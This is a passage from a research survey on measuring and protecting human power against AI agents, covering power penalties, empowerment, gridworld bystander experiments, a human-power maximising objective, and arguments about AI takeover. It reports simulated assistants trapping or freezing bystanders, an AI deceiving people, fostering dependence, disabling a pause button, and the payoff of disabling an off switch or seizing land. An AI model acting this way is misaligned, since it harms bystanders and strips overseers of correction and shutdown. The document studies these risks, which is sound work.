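| Kitchen | Training | Task reward | Power over cook 1 | Power over cook 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Task reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Ordinary | SBPR | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| Ordinary | PRIM | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
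| Explosive | Task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosive | SBPR | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
| Explosive | PRIM | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

Power can exceed the total reward because it adds up a separate threat at every step. In the ordinary kitchen, both methods reduced reward by about 10% and total power by more than half. The drop in reward is about what we would expect if both cooks switched to their private pots and made eight soups instead of nine.

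In the explosive kitchen, the cooks trained only on task reward were one wrong move away from an explosion. The figures for the two cooks varied widely between runs, partly because chance determined which of them used the shared pot. SBPR didn't solve the problem. With λ at 0.0001 and 105 steps per game, an attack occurs in only about 1% of games. Li and Dennis found that SBPR sometimes learned to avoid the explosion after a lot of tuning. PRIM avoided it with the same 10% loss of reward as before.

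Neither cook ever had the goal of spoiling the soup, so these experiments measure how vulnerable each agent is to the other, not how hostile they are. Li and Dennis consider this an advantage, because the same precaution protects an agent whether its co-player breaks down, comes under an attacker's control or acquires new incentives.

### Power through messages

In *The Power in Communication*, the most direct successor that a search found, Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi (2024) extend the penalty to communication. They point out that an agent that relies on messages gives power to whoever sends them. When they calculate a co-player's power, they include the worst possible message as well as the worst possible action.

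In one test, three predators with a narrow field of view search a five-by-five grid for prey and tell each other what they find. Predators trained without the penalty always succeeded when they could communicate and shared the same interests. Their success rate fell to 84% without messages, and to zero in a competitive setting with messages. Predators trained with the penalty always succeeded in all three settings.

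In the other test, a "blue" agent has to open its door together with a "red" agent, and another agent tells it whether red is an opponent. With full trust, they finish in two steps. The blue agent trained with the penalty waits and takes three, which halves its reward. When Piazza and colleagues made the messages misleading, this agent's average reward was 0.497, compared with 0.368 for one trained without the penalty.

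### Empowerment

Other work studies assistants meant to make a person more powerful. An assistant can help by inferring what the person wants, but this is often difficult. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes an assistant that instead tries to increase the influence of the person's actions on the world.

The usual measure of that influence is empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what its sensors register later:

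empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's action, or sequence of actions, in state s, and S′ is what the agent observes some number of steps later. I is mutual information, the average number of bits of information that one variable gives about the other. The maximum is over all ways of randomising among the actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about, so two results give 1 bit and four give 2 bits.

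Three simpler measures also ignore goals. An assistant could maximise the variance of the person's final positions, the number of states the person can reach, or the entropy of the distribution over those states, meaning how unpredictable the final state is. Chance can raise these measures even when the person has no control. Suppose pressing a button spins a wheel with eight equally likely results. The person can reach eight states, and the entropy is 3 bits, but their empowerment is zero because nothing they do affects which result comes up. Variance can also be higher when the person can reach two distant rooms than when they can reach a dozen nearby ones.

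Empowerment and POWER can also disagree. Turner and colleagues compare them on pairs of small environments like the following. A traveller chooses one of two lunch stops and then ends up permanently in one of two towns. On one map, each stop leads to only one of the towns, while on the other, both stops lead to both towns.

| | Each stop leads to one town | Each stop leads to both towns |
|---|---|---|
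| Empowerment over one step | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Empowerment over two or more steps | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| POWER (uniform rewards, γ = 0.5) | 37/60 | 40/60 |

The traveller can always choose between two final states, so the two maps have the same empowerment over every horizon. But on the first map, the traveller may have to skip the better lunch to reach the better town, so POWER is lower there. The difference in POWER shrinks as γ approaches 1, because lunch then matters less.

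Empowerment also requires a choice of horizon. If an agent can step from a hall into either of two rooms, and both rooms lead only back to the hall, its empowerment in the hall is 1 bit over an odd number of steps and zero over an even number.

Oberman criticises both measures. POWER depends on a distribution of goals, although each person has particular goals, and it counts good fortune as power. In terminal state A of the Left/Right example, for instance, empowerment is zero but POWER isn't. Empowerment avoids both problems, but a fall in it doesn't measure how much of what they wanted a person has lost.

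### One assistant and two people

Disempower-Grid is a set of simulated worlds for testing what happens to bystanders when an assistant helps someone else. Each world is a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, and contains an assistant, a user and a bystander. The user and the bystander each get a reward of 1 for reaching their own goal, whatever happens to the other. The program that generates the grids checks that each person has a route to their goal, so both can succeed. The assistant's training takes no account of the bystander.

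Experiments in Disempower-Grid compared two objectives for an assistant. One is to maximise the user's empowerment without knowing anyone's goal. The other is to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The experiments tested each objective with four sets of abilities, on 100 random layouts per set, and measured how often the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant acting at random did.

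| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance, without occupying a cell | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The standard errors are 2 to 5 percentage points. Chance could explain the difference between the two objectives in the first two rows, but the difference is large in the last two. Knowing the user's goal therefore didn't protect the bystander, and it made the bystander's outcome much worse once the assistant had more abilities.

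The developers also looked at the layouts where the bystander lost the most. When the assistant could only push boxes, it pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the game. It did this only when maximising empowerment. When it could also pull, it rearranged the boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it, though not in every training run.

In the third set of layouts, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The user's goal never appeared in that corner, so the assistant had no reason to move the box and left it there. In the fourth set, the assistant froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

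The trapped bystander case shows how much the percentages depend on the baseline. The baseline is a random assistant, which sometimes moves the box by accident, so an assistant that ignores the box counts as disempowering the bystander. If the baseline were no assistant, ignoring the box would not count as harm. The percentages therefore combine harm the assistant causes with help it fails to give.

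Making the assistant more capable didn't always increase harm to the bystander. Under the empowerment objective, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant could move any box and no longer occupied a cell. The developers suggest that an assistant with more ways to help the user is less likely to need one that hurts the bystander.

They also prove that the bystander loses at least η × δ − ε, where η is how much more often the trained assistant takes actions that help the user and hurt the bystander than the reference assistant does, δ is the least the bystander loses from each such action, and ε is the most the bystander could gain in other ways. The bound is almost just arithmetic, since one must already know how much each action harms the bystander. But it shows that having the opportunity to harm the bystander is not enough, and that the assistant must take it more often than the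 reference assistant would.

### What the assistant assumes about people

The large gap in the last row probably comes from how the assistant estimates empowerment. The assistant simulates the user trying each possible first action while everyone else moves at random, followed by two more steps in which everyone moves at random. The estimate is how much the user's first action reveals about where the user ends up.

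The assistant that maximises this number already expects the bystander to wander, so it gains little by stopping the bystander. The assistant that infers the user's goal may treat the bystander's movements as noise that gets in the user's way, and freezing the bystander removes that noise. The developers proposed this explanation as a hypothesis but didn't test it separately.

The assumption of random movement can also mislead the assistant about the user. In training, the user takes the shortest path to a goal, so the assistant may block the bystander to clear a way to places the user will never visit. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes the control an agent could have in principle, the control it believes it has, and what it can actually do. The estimate in Disempower-Grid fits none of these exactly, because it measures the control a person would have if everybody moved at random after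 the first step.

### Helping both people

One remedy is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. The developers tested this on another 110 layouts, in which a person has to pick up a key before entering a goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. When the assistant maximised the sum instead, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and didn't change significantly in the others.

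The bystander's reward also rose, but the user's fell, both by statistically significant amounts. The developers weighted the two people equally and point out that the method does not determine whose empowerment should count for more. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them can do, which is part of the wider problem of measuring the power of many people at once.

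### Bottlenecks and dependence

In the nine-cell experiment, the AI reduced the human's POWER mainly because each agent's reward depended on where the other stood. In Disempower-Grid, both people care only about their own position, and the conflict arises because the assistant can get in the way.

An assistant can lower a bystander's POWER by standing in a doorway. Suppose a patient bystander can go to room A, or through the doorway to room B or C, and the rewards for the three rooms are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. The bystander's POWER is 3/4 if the doorway is clear and 1/2 if the assistant blocks it permanently. These values don't depend on what the user wants, and the assistant may be standing there only because the doorway is a convenient place for helping the user.

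Adversarial power captures only part of this danger because it considers a single bad move. Suppose the bystander is two steps from a goal that gives a one-time reward of 1, and γ is 0.9, so the bystander expects 0.81. If the assistant blocks the way for one step, the bystander gets 0.729 instead, so the assistant's adversarial power is 0.081. If the assistant never moves out of the way, the bystander loses the full 0.81. Li and Dennis list deviations of more than one step as future work.

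The shared pot in the kitchen is a bottleneck too, but the cooks have a reason to use it because it yields an extra soup. Removing one cook's power over the other therefore lowers the reward for both. In Disempower-Grid, the user loses reward when the bystander is protected and gains nothing in return. A team that shares its reward can choose its own λ, but a user and a bystander may disagree about the right value.

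Dependence can also grow through use. In Oberman's model, a person follows the oracle's advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done without it. Each message can raise ε, for example by flattering the person, and ε falls if the oracle stops encouraging reliance. Oberman compares this to someone who asks for driving directions and stops checking them because they are usually right. After a year, that person can no longer find the way alone.

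If the oracle can recommend anything the person could do, then for any goal, a higher ε never raises the value the person can guarantee and may lower it. This is true even if the oracle means well, because the guaranteed value must hold whatever the oracle recommends. An oracle rewarded for the person's approval in each round has a reason to encourage reliance if it is patient enough, since influence gained now is useful later. In Oberman's worked example, the optimal oracle encourages reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen.

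## Can an AI measure and protect the power of many people at once?

An assistant that protects the power of several people needs one measure of power that works for all of them, and a rule for weighing one person's loss against another's gain. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham propose both in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. Their AI's only task is to increase a score that depends solely on people's present and future power, and it doesn't need to find out what anyone wants.

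### Counting the goals a person can reach

The setting is a stochastic game between an AI and any number of people. A goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which a person is at home, and the person reaches the goal when the world enters one of them. For every goal g that person h might have, the AI estimates V(s, g), the probability that h will reach g from state s by trying to. Goals that take longer to reach count for less. The person's power in state s is

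power of h = log₂ Σ V(s, g)^ζ

Σ adds over all the person's possible goals, and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1. We call the sum inside the logarithm the person's number of effective goals. For the table, we set ζ = 2, treat each outcome as a separate goal and ignore delays.

| Situation | Chance of reaching each goal | Effective goals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sure choice between two outcomes | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 bit |
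| One fixed outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| A choice between two coin tosses with four distinct outcomes | 1/2 each | 1 | 0 bits |
| One coin toss, no choice | 1/2 each | 1/2 | −1 bit |
| A wheel with eight equally likely results, no choice | 1/8 each | 1/8 | −3 bits |

The choice between two coin tosses makes more outcomes possible than the sure choice, but the person can't rely on any of them. With ζ at 1, both choices would be worth 1 bit. A larger ζ favours reaching a few goals reliably over having a slim chance at many.

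When chance decides the outcome, as with the wheel, power is negative and empowerment is zero. Heitzig and Potham prove that, for a single choice by a fully rational person, power is at least empowerment minus a penalty for randomness. The penalty is ζ − 1 times the number of bits of uncertainty about the outcome that remain after the person acts. Power equals this lower bound in all five rows of the table.

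POWER assumes that the agent plays optimally for each goal. V(s, g) instead depends on how the AI expects the person to behave, including their mistakes, so extra options can lower a person's power by confusing them.

### People who don't know what the AI will do

Whether a person reaches a goal also depends on what everyone else does, so the problem of choosing among several equilibria returns. Heitzig and Potham avoid it by not assuming an equilibrium. The AI models each person as holding fixed beliefs, based partly on social norms, about how other people behave. It also assumes that each person expects the AI to take the action that is worst for their goal, among those the AI has not ruled out.

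Neither assumption refers to the AI's actual plan, so the AI can first predict what people will do and then choose its own policy. If no state can recur, it can solve the whole game by working backwards from the end, and the solution is unique. Instead of choosing an equilibrium, the modeller has to choose beliefs, which may be false.

If states can recur, the equations may again have several solutions, even with one person. This is because the modelled person is only roughly rational, picking each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × value), where β (beta) measures how rational they are. Suppose someone can stay in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step or leave for one that gives nothing. If they expect to leave soon by mistake, they see little value in staying, so they are likely to leave soon. At γ = 0.99 and β = 0.2, we calculate that the equations have three solutions,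 in which the person's chance of staying at each step is about 63%, 93% or almost 100%.

The assumption that people expect the worst gives the AI a reason to make commitments. Suppose a person wants either task A or task B, and only the AI can do them. If the AI just does A, the person has one certain outcome and 0 bits of power. The AI could instead commit to doing A if the person presses button 1 and B if they press button 2. A person who understands this commitment can get either task, so they have 1 bit.

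If the AI plans to respond this way but doesn't tell anyone, the person doesn't know which button is which. They press one at random and get what they want half the time, so they have half an effective goal, or −1 bit, which in this model is worse than having no say.

A commitment helps more when the person presses the right button more reliably. If they do so with probability p, they have 2p² effective goals, which exceeds 1 only if p is above about 0.71. Below that, the AI would do one of the tasks without asking. The AI gives up options for somebody else's benefit, unlike the driver in Chicken who throws away the steering wheel.

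### Adding up power across people

Once the AI has estimated everybody's power, it combines the results into a score for the current state:

score = −( Σ (effective goals of h)^(−ξ) )^η

The Σ sums over people. The parameter ξ (xi) controls how strongly the score favours those with the least power, and η (eta) plays a similar role across time. The score is always negative, and better states have scores closer to zero. The AI's long-term objective is the discounted sum of these scores.

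With both parameters set to 1, two people with 2 effective goals each give a score of −(1/2 + 1/2) = −1. If one has 4 and the other has 1, the score is −(1/4 + 1) = −1.25. Both cases have 2 bits in total, but the AI prefers the equal split.

Suppose someone has 1 bit of power, equivalent to a single yes-or-no choice. At ξ = 1, taking that choice away counts as a loss of 1/2, while the gain from helping one other person who already has 1 bit can approach 1/2 but never reach it. Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 for this reason and relate it to the idea of minimal individual rights.

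At ξ = 1, the protection can fail when more than one other person benefits. Three people with 1 bit each give a score of −1.5. If one of them loses their only choice, the score still improves if the other two each end up with more than 4 effective goals. In general, ξ protects a person's last choice against gains by up to 2^ξ − 1 others who start with 1 bit each. Protecting it against gains by eight billion others would require a ξ of about 33. Someone with 1 bit less than another person would then count more than eight billion times as much, so the AI would give almost no weight to anyone except the least powerful.

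Favoring an equal split of power doesn't always lead the AI to split resources equally. If a person's power in bits rises in proportion to their resources, the AI divides resources equally. But suppose power rises with the square of a person's share, so that half the resources give a person a quarter of a bit and all of them give 1 bit. With two people, giving everything to one then scores −1.5 and an equal split scores −1.68, so the AI chooses the unequal split.

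With η above 1, the AI also penalizes bad moments that are offset by good ones. It prefers two people taking turns having 1 and 2 bits of power to both having 1 bit now and 2 bits later. At η = 1, it is indifferent between the two.

### Why the AI maximises only softly

The AI chooses each action with a probability proportional to (−expected score)^(−β_r), so it doesn't always take the action with the best expected score. The parameter β_r measures how strictly it maximises the score. Heitzig and Potham used β_r = 5 in their experiment. If the AI had to choose permanently between the equal and the unequal split above, it would pick the equal one 75% of the time.

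Their main reason is that the formula almost certainly misses some subtle aspects of power, and an AI that maximised it fully might drive those aspects to terrible values. Occasional departures from the best action also let the AI improve its model of the world. The particular rule is useful too, because an unforeseen change that multiplied everyone's chances of reaching their goals by the same factor would not affect the AI's probability of choosing each action.

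But softness is dangerous when a single mistake could do serious harm. An AI with two options, one ten times as bad as the other, would choose the worse one about once in 100,000 decisions. Heitzig and Potham discuss an AI that keeps acquiring switches, some of which could destroy the world. Because it will sometimes flip the wrong one, it eventually does better to stop acquiring them. They suggest that the AI could plan as if it will act clumsily, then act more carefully than it assumed.

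### What the AI would do

Heitzig and Potham work out their AI's behaviour in small examples. It offers a person about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, or about 19 when β = 3 and ζ = 2, because a roughly rational person makes more mistakes when there are more options. An AI that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer as many options as it could.

With a menu of 19 options, the person picks the one they want only 53% of the time. With five options they would succeed 83% of the time, but the formula gives the longer menu a higher score, about 5.3 effective goals (19 × 0.53²) compared with about 3.5 (5 × 0.83²). Most people would probably prefer the shorter menu. A higher ζ would shorten the menu that scores best.

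The AI also weighs the risk of handing over something harmful. Suppose a person has 100 effective goals, and the AI could give them a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds at most one effective goal. If the AI's discount rate is 0.99, it provides the pill only if the chance that the person takes it is below about one in a million per step.

Some of the behaviour is less welcome. In one example, the AI opens a series of boxes full of switches, each of which controls some aspect of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The AI hands those over and keeps the rest, since passing them on would take time and help nobody, so it ends up with more control than people have. If the next box opens only after someone has flipped all the remaining switches, the AI flips them.

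The AI may also deceive people for their own good. One example is a version of Chicken in which each of two people has a single goal. A person's probability of reaching it is 1 if they go straight while the other swerves, 3/4 if both swerve, 1/3 if they swerve while the other goes straight, and 1/6 if both go straight. With ζ at 2 and the other parameters at 1, the score is −10 in the two equilibria where one person swerves and the other goes straight. If the AI can make each person believe that the other will go straight, both swerve and the score rises to −3.6. Both beliefs are false, but each person has a 3/4 chance of reaching their goal.

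The paper's only learning experiment uses a gridworld in which a locked door separates a person from the cell they want to reach. The AI doesn't know which cell that is, and treats every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. Moving away matters because the assistants in Disempower-Grid often did harm by standing in a passage. But the gridworld contains only one person, so the experiment doesn't test the rule for adding up power across people.

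### The 2026 version

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, from August 2026, justifies the same approach more rigorously. The earlier paper chose several of its formulas for their convenient properties. The new one starts from a list of desired properties and proves which formulas satisfy them.

One desideratum is that delaying all goals equally must not change which situation counts as better. Another is that a person's power in two unrelated situations adds up. Someone who controls two independent light switches, for example, has 1 bit from each and 2 bits overall. Together with the preference for reliable goals and a few technical conditions, these imply the logarithmic formula for one person's power. For groups, a further desideratum is that adding someone with unlimited power must not change the total, which keeps the measure focused on people who lack power. The combined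 power of a group is then

−log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power of h)

This converts the earlier sum over people into bits. Two people with 1 bit each have a combined power of 0 bits, and two people with 2 bits and 0 bits have −0.32 bits. The paper shows that no rule of this kind can also make a whole group's power across unrelated situations equal the sum of its power in each.

The 2026 paper combines moments in time in a similar way and adds a parameter ρ (rho), which controls how much the AI dislikes uncertainty about the future. If ρ is 1, the new formulas reduce to the old objective, and the new rule for choosing actions gives the same probabilities as the old one. The paper therefore mainly contributes a justification for the formulas and some freedom to vary them.

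The predictions about behaviour change a little. People no longer have to expect the worst from the AI. They only have to treat any action it hasn't ruled out as possible. With one perfectly rational person, the AI still never does worse by committing to the policy it would follow anyway, and it usually does better.

The paper also revises how often the AI asks for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, each question takes one step, and the person's discount rate is 0.99. The person's chance of getting what they want, discounted for delay, is 0.891 if the AI obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks once and 0.958 if it asks twice. The AI therefore asks once. The 2025 paper left out the delay of the first round and concluded that the AI would ask twice.

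Both papers predict that the AI will usually let a person pause it but prevent them from destroying it, since destruction would remove its help for good. In an example from the 2026 paper, a person has 100 effective goals with the AI's help and 90 while it is paused, and a working pause button raises the 100 to 101. The AI keeps the button enabled only if it expects the person to press it in fewer than about one step in eleven, so it disables the button for the people it expects to use it most. A person who often wants to pause the AI may have good reasons that the AI's model doesn't include.

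In the 2026 version, the AI still tends to gain power and manipulate people's beliefs. The paper suggests countering the manipulation with a penalty for the gap between what people expect each other to do and what they will actually do. It also notes that the AI behaves in these ways only when doing so increases people's combined power, and leaves open whether the behaviours are undesirable.

### Whose goals, and whose model of the world?

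The score is only as accurate as the model the AI uses to calculate it. Both papers warn that faulty training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model, a kind of wishful thinking. For example, an AI that overestimated people's rationality would give too high a score to long menus and complicated commitments that nobody could use. Soft maximisation limits how far the AI exploits such an error but doesn't correct it.

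The list of possible goals also affects the result. Suppose one person can choose among sixteen kinds of tea but can't leave their town, and another has only one kind of tea but can choose whether to emigrate. If the list contains an entry for every kind of tea, the first person has 4 bits of power and the second has 1, so the AI will prioritize the second person. If the list treats all tea as the same, the second person has more power. POWER similarly depends on the distribution of goals.

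One remedy in the 2026 paper is to make every state of the world a possible goal, so that nobody has to list the goals. But then the result depends on how finely the model distinguishes states. The paper also suggests that the AI could begin with all goals equally weighted and gradually learn which ones people have, which would make it more like an assistant that infers a person's wishes.

The list of goals also affects comparisons between people. Probabilities, unlike rewards, need no common unit, because a 50% chance is the same for everyone. But if the AI's list contains twice as many goals for one person as for another, with equal chances of success, the first person's measured power is one bit higher. To compare their power, someone has to decide that the same list suits both.

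The formula also lowers the score with each added person, because every person contributes a negative term. Two people with 1 bit each have a score of −1, and three have −1.5, although nobody is worse off. An AI that could influence the number of births would therefore have a reason to keep it low, and much would depend on whether a person who dies still counts. Both papers mention population ethics, and the question of who counts as human, as likely problems in very large settings, and add that other approaches share these problems.

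The score does not include the AI's own power, so an AI that acquires resources or protects itself from destruction is following the objective correctly as long as people's power rises. The 2026 paper calls it debatable whether it is a problem for the AI's power to grow along with people's. The answer depends on the AI continuing to work as intended. If it fails or someone corrupts it, people may have lost the ability to manage without it.

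Both papers propose a precaution against this, similar to the imaginary adversary in Li and Dennis's training method. The AI's model could include a small chance, at every step, that the AI stops working or starts minimising human power. The AI would then avoid making people depend on it. This precaution is optional, and the main results don't include it.

The 2026 paper also describes a more modest use for the measure, only as a limit on what an AI may do. The AI could help whoever it works for in the usual way but avoid any action it expects to reduce people's combined power in the long run.

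Both papers call for independent attempts to find flaws in the approach, and for tests in large environments with real people. The 2026 paper adds that it did not study people's power to affect each other's goals. This is a considerable gap in a measure for groups because, in the Chicken example, each person's chances depend mostly on what the other does.

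## Do these results show that power-seeking AI would disempower people?

Heitzig and Potham's AI would raise people's power on purpose. The work on POWER in games began with the opposite fear, that a capable AI would lower people's power as a side effect of pursuing almost any goal. Turner stated this fear in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (2020): "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." This conjecture motivated Stavrianos and Turner's constant-sum theorem.

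Turner defines a catastrophe as something that destroys someone's ability to get what they want. A goal is unaligned if an optimal, far-sighted agent with that goal might not do what people want. Turner gives two reasons for the conjecture. First, people who keep control over the future can still do reasonably well by their own values. Second, an AI realistically has a reason to take that control only if doing so gives it more power to pursue its own goal.

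Turner illustrates the conflict with two agents, Ogre and Giant, each rewarded for its own power. Ogre needs resources for most of the things it might do, and Giant keeps them for itself, so Ogre gains by overthrowing Giant. Turner thinks the same competition usually arises between agents that want power only as a means to other goals. He allows for exceptions, such as an AI whose only optimal policy is to do nothing, which is unaligned but harmless, and an AI that wants to hurt people, which is catastrophic for a different reason.

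A commenter on the Alignment Forum noticed that the sentence has two readings. It can mean that most unaligned goals lead to catastrophe, or only that power-seeking is the usual reason when they do. The commenter took Turner to mean the weaker claim, but a prediction that AI would disempower people needs the stronger one. The argument for it has five steps:

1. Capable agents with most goals seek POWER.
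2. POWER is scarce, so one agent's gain costs others.
3. An AI's goals will not be close enough to people's goals to offset this cost.
4. Therefore people lose POWER.
5. This loss is disempowerment in the sense that matters.

### Do capable agents seek POWER?

The single-agent theorems support the first step if the agent is alone or other agents never react to its goal. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* reaches a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions about the environment. In his model, an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches an outcome, and its power depends on which lotteries over outcomes it can bring about. The agent's utilities are random, with every reassignment of the same utilities to different outcomes equally likely, and it will almost certainly prefer some outcomes to others.

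Tarsney shows that such an agent will probably choose a strictly larger set of lotteries over a smaller one. If the larger set lets the agent improve on every lottery in the smaller set in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. He suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to having this effect, since they help with almost any goal.

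Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can always predict what most agents will choose in these cases. We can describe the two positions his proof compares with four outcomes. In position X, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In position Y, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

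| Agent | Utilities of the four outcomes | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Nearly all agents choose X if nearly all are easy to please, and Y if nearly all are hard to please. So POWER's ranking of the two positions depends on the distribution of goals.

We can better predict what an agent will do when it can get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility prefers another position to this one, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney contrasts this with a world of many competing agents, where even the strongest can't hope to get close to absolute power. Seeking power there is risky and means giving up some attractive options, such as a quiet private life, so the general tendency to seek power may be of little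 help in predicting what agents will do.

Tarsney leaves the size of this effect to future research, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and there are so many outcomes that absolute power is worth almost 1. An attempt to get it succeeds with probability q, and failure is worth 0. If the agent doesn't try, it can choose among k outcomes already within reach. The attempt is better if all k are worth less than q, which is true for a share q^k of goals.

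| Outcomes already within reach | Attempt succeeds 50% of the time | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 73% | 97% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 90% |

An agent with ten decent alternatives almost never gambles at even odds, but for most goals it gambles when success is nearly certain. Other agents can make an attempt less likely to succeed, and they can offer the agent an alternative worth keeping.

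### From useful to pursued

Thorstad objects that an agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful for the agent's goals. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for disempowerment needs what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue something like power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The theorems show that many goals favour more POWER over less, but not that an agent would sacrifice everything else for it.

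A defender can answer that an optimal policy already takes all of the agent's goals into account, including any scruples. This is true of the theorems, but the dispute is then about which goals are likely. Tarsney considers agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake. He concedes that no choice would then be certain, but he thinks an agent we know nothing about is as likely to enjoy seeking power as to dislike it, so the tendency to seek power might still hold on average. Thorstad doesn't accept that we know so little about agents that people have designed and trained.

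He also objects to counting states, using what he calls the Dreamland Problem. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the AI can only count sheep in various ways. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything else the AI could do, so the theorems imply that most goals favour going there permanently. If real agents would do this, designers have an easy fix. If they would instead see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then the number of states doesn't show that they would avoid shutdown either.

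The objection works against any result that treats outcomes as interchangeable, including Tarsney's result about agents with more lotteries. But it doesn't affect his claim that absolute power is at least as good as any other position for every utility function, which holds however finely the modeller divides the outcomes.

### Absolute power and other people

In Tarsney's framework, several agents can have absolute power at once. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but are so meek that they would agree to anything else one of them suggested. Each of them could therefore get any pizza. POWER has the same feature because it takes the others' behaviour as given. If people want different things and refuse to defer, Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous, since one person can get their way only if the others can't prevent it. He recommends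 a formal study of when this gives agents a reason to disempower each other.

If an AI can force any outcome it likes, whatever people do, then people can't rule out any outcome. For every goal they might have, the most they can guarantee is the worst outcome for that goal, so they have no power when power is measured by what a player can guarantee.

People's POWER can still be high, because it depends on what the AI would actually do. If the AI always carried out people's wishes, they could get anything they wanted. So where the prediction of power-seeking is strongest, people lose their guarantees, but whether they lose POWER depends on the AI's goals.

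### Must somebody else lose POWER?

The constant-sum theorem proves that POWER is scarce only in the case where players have exactly opposed interests. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that arguments applying scarcity more widely are ambiguous between two kinds of power. If one party has illegitimate power over another, the other is necessarily worse off in that respect. But one party can gain power to achieve things without reducing anyone else's. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and patients also gain years in which to do what they want. Arguments that AI would seek power are about this second kind, so they don't by themselves imply that anyone would lose power.

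The usual reason to expect people to lose power is that an AI would compete with them for resources. An AI that steals land or uses up a limited stock of ore leaves less for people, but one that invents a better way of mining may increase the supply for everyone. People and the AI can also use the same knowledge, such as a vaccine formula, at the same time. Such new technology raises total reward, so both sides can gain POWER.

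An AI can also harm people by using its power without taking anything from them. Bales cites the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that someone who plants trees or poisons a forest also decides what later generations can do there.

### Trade and the cost of conflict

Fighting may not be worthwhile even over resources that only one side can have. Bales compares an AI with a country that wants what another country produces. War harms even the winner, and victory is uncertain, so a selfish country may do better by trading. An AI that used force would face retaliation from people, perhaps helped by AIs they still control. If several AIs competed for power, people could also form alliances with some of them.

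For example, suppose an AI and a group of people each hold 5 units of land, and each side wants only land or its equivalent. War destroys 2 of the 10 units, and the winner takes the other 8. Without trade, the AI gains from war on average only if its chance of winning is above 62.5%. If trade raises the value of peace from 5 to 6 for each side, that threshold rises to 75%.

An AI that is certain to win gets 8 from war and 6 from peace, so it attacks anyway. In general, such an AI prefers peace only if its gain from trade plus the destruction caused by war is worth at least as much as everything people own. Here the sum is 3, but people own 5.

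In what Bales calls the Goldilocks zone of capabilities, an AI is strong enough to overpower people but still needs their labour or has reason to fear them. A less capable AI can't control people, and a more capable one has little reason to, since it can do the work better itself and nobody can threaten it. Some AIs may pass through this zone as they improve, but it might not exist.

The land example shows why being above the zone isn't necessarily safe. People there can offer little in trade and do little damage in a war, but their land is still worth 5. Bales makes the same point about resources, arguing that an AI may take what people need without any interest in controlling them.

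Bales gives more weight to the scope of an AI's goals. An AI that has to advise on one stock trade within the next minute needs few resources, but one that wants to make as much money as possible, forever, can always use more. The second kind might take almost everything, and might see even minor interference as a threat. Bales considers the arguments that AIs will have such broad goals speculative, and concludes that the question is unsettled.

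Trade can also be harmful. Critics say that US-backed lending institutions and China's Belt and Road investments are ways to control poorer countries. An AI might similarly use economic pressure instead of force.

### The advantage of blocking others

Defenders of the argument can answer that people not only occupy land but can also switch an AI off or build a rival to it, so an AI with almost any goal has some reason to stop them. In Harris and Suo's maze, the AI benefited from blocking a human whose goal was unrelated to its own.

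How much POWER an AI gains by disabling its off switch depends on how likely people are to use the switch. Suppose an AI is at the fork in the Left/Right example, where its POWER is 2/3 if nobody interferes. Shutdown is worth another uniform draw, which averages 1/2. If people shut the AI down 10% of the time, whatever its goal, its POWER is 0.65, so disabling the switch adds only 1/60. An AI that gave up more POWER than this to disable the switch would end up with less than if it had left the switch alone. If people were certain to shut it down, disabling the switch would add 1/6.

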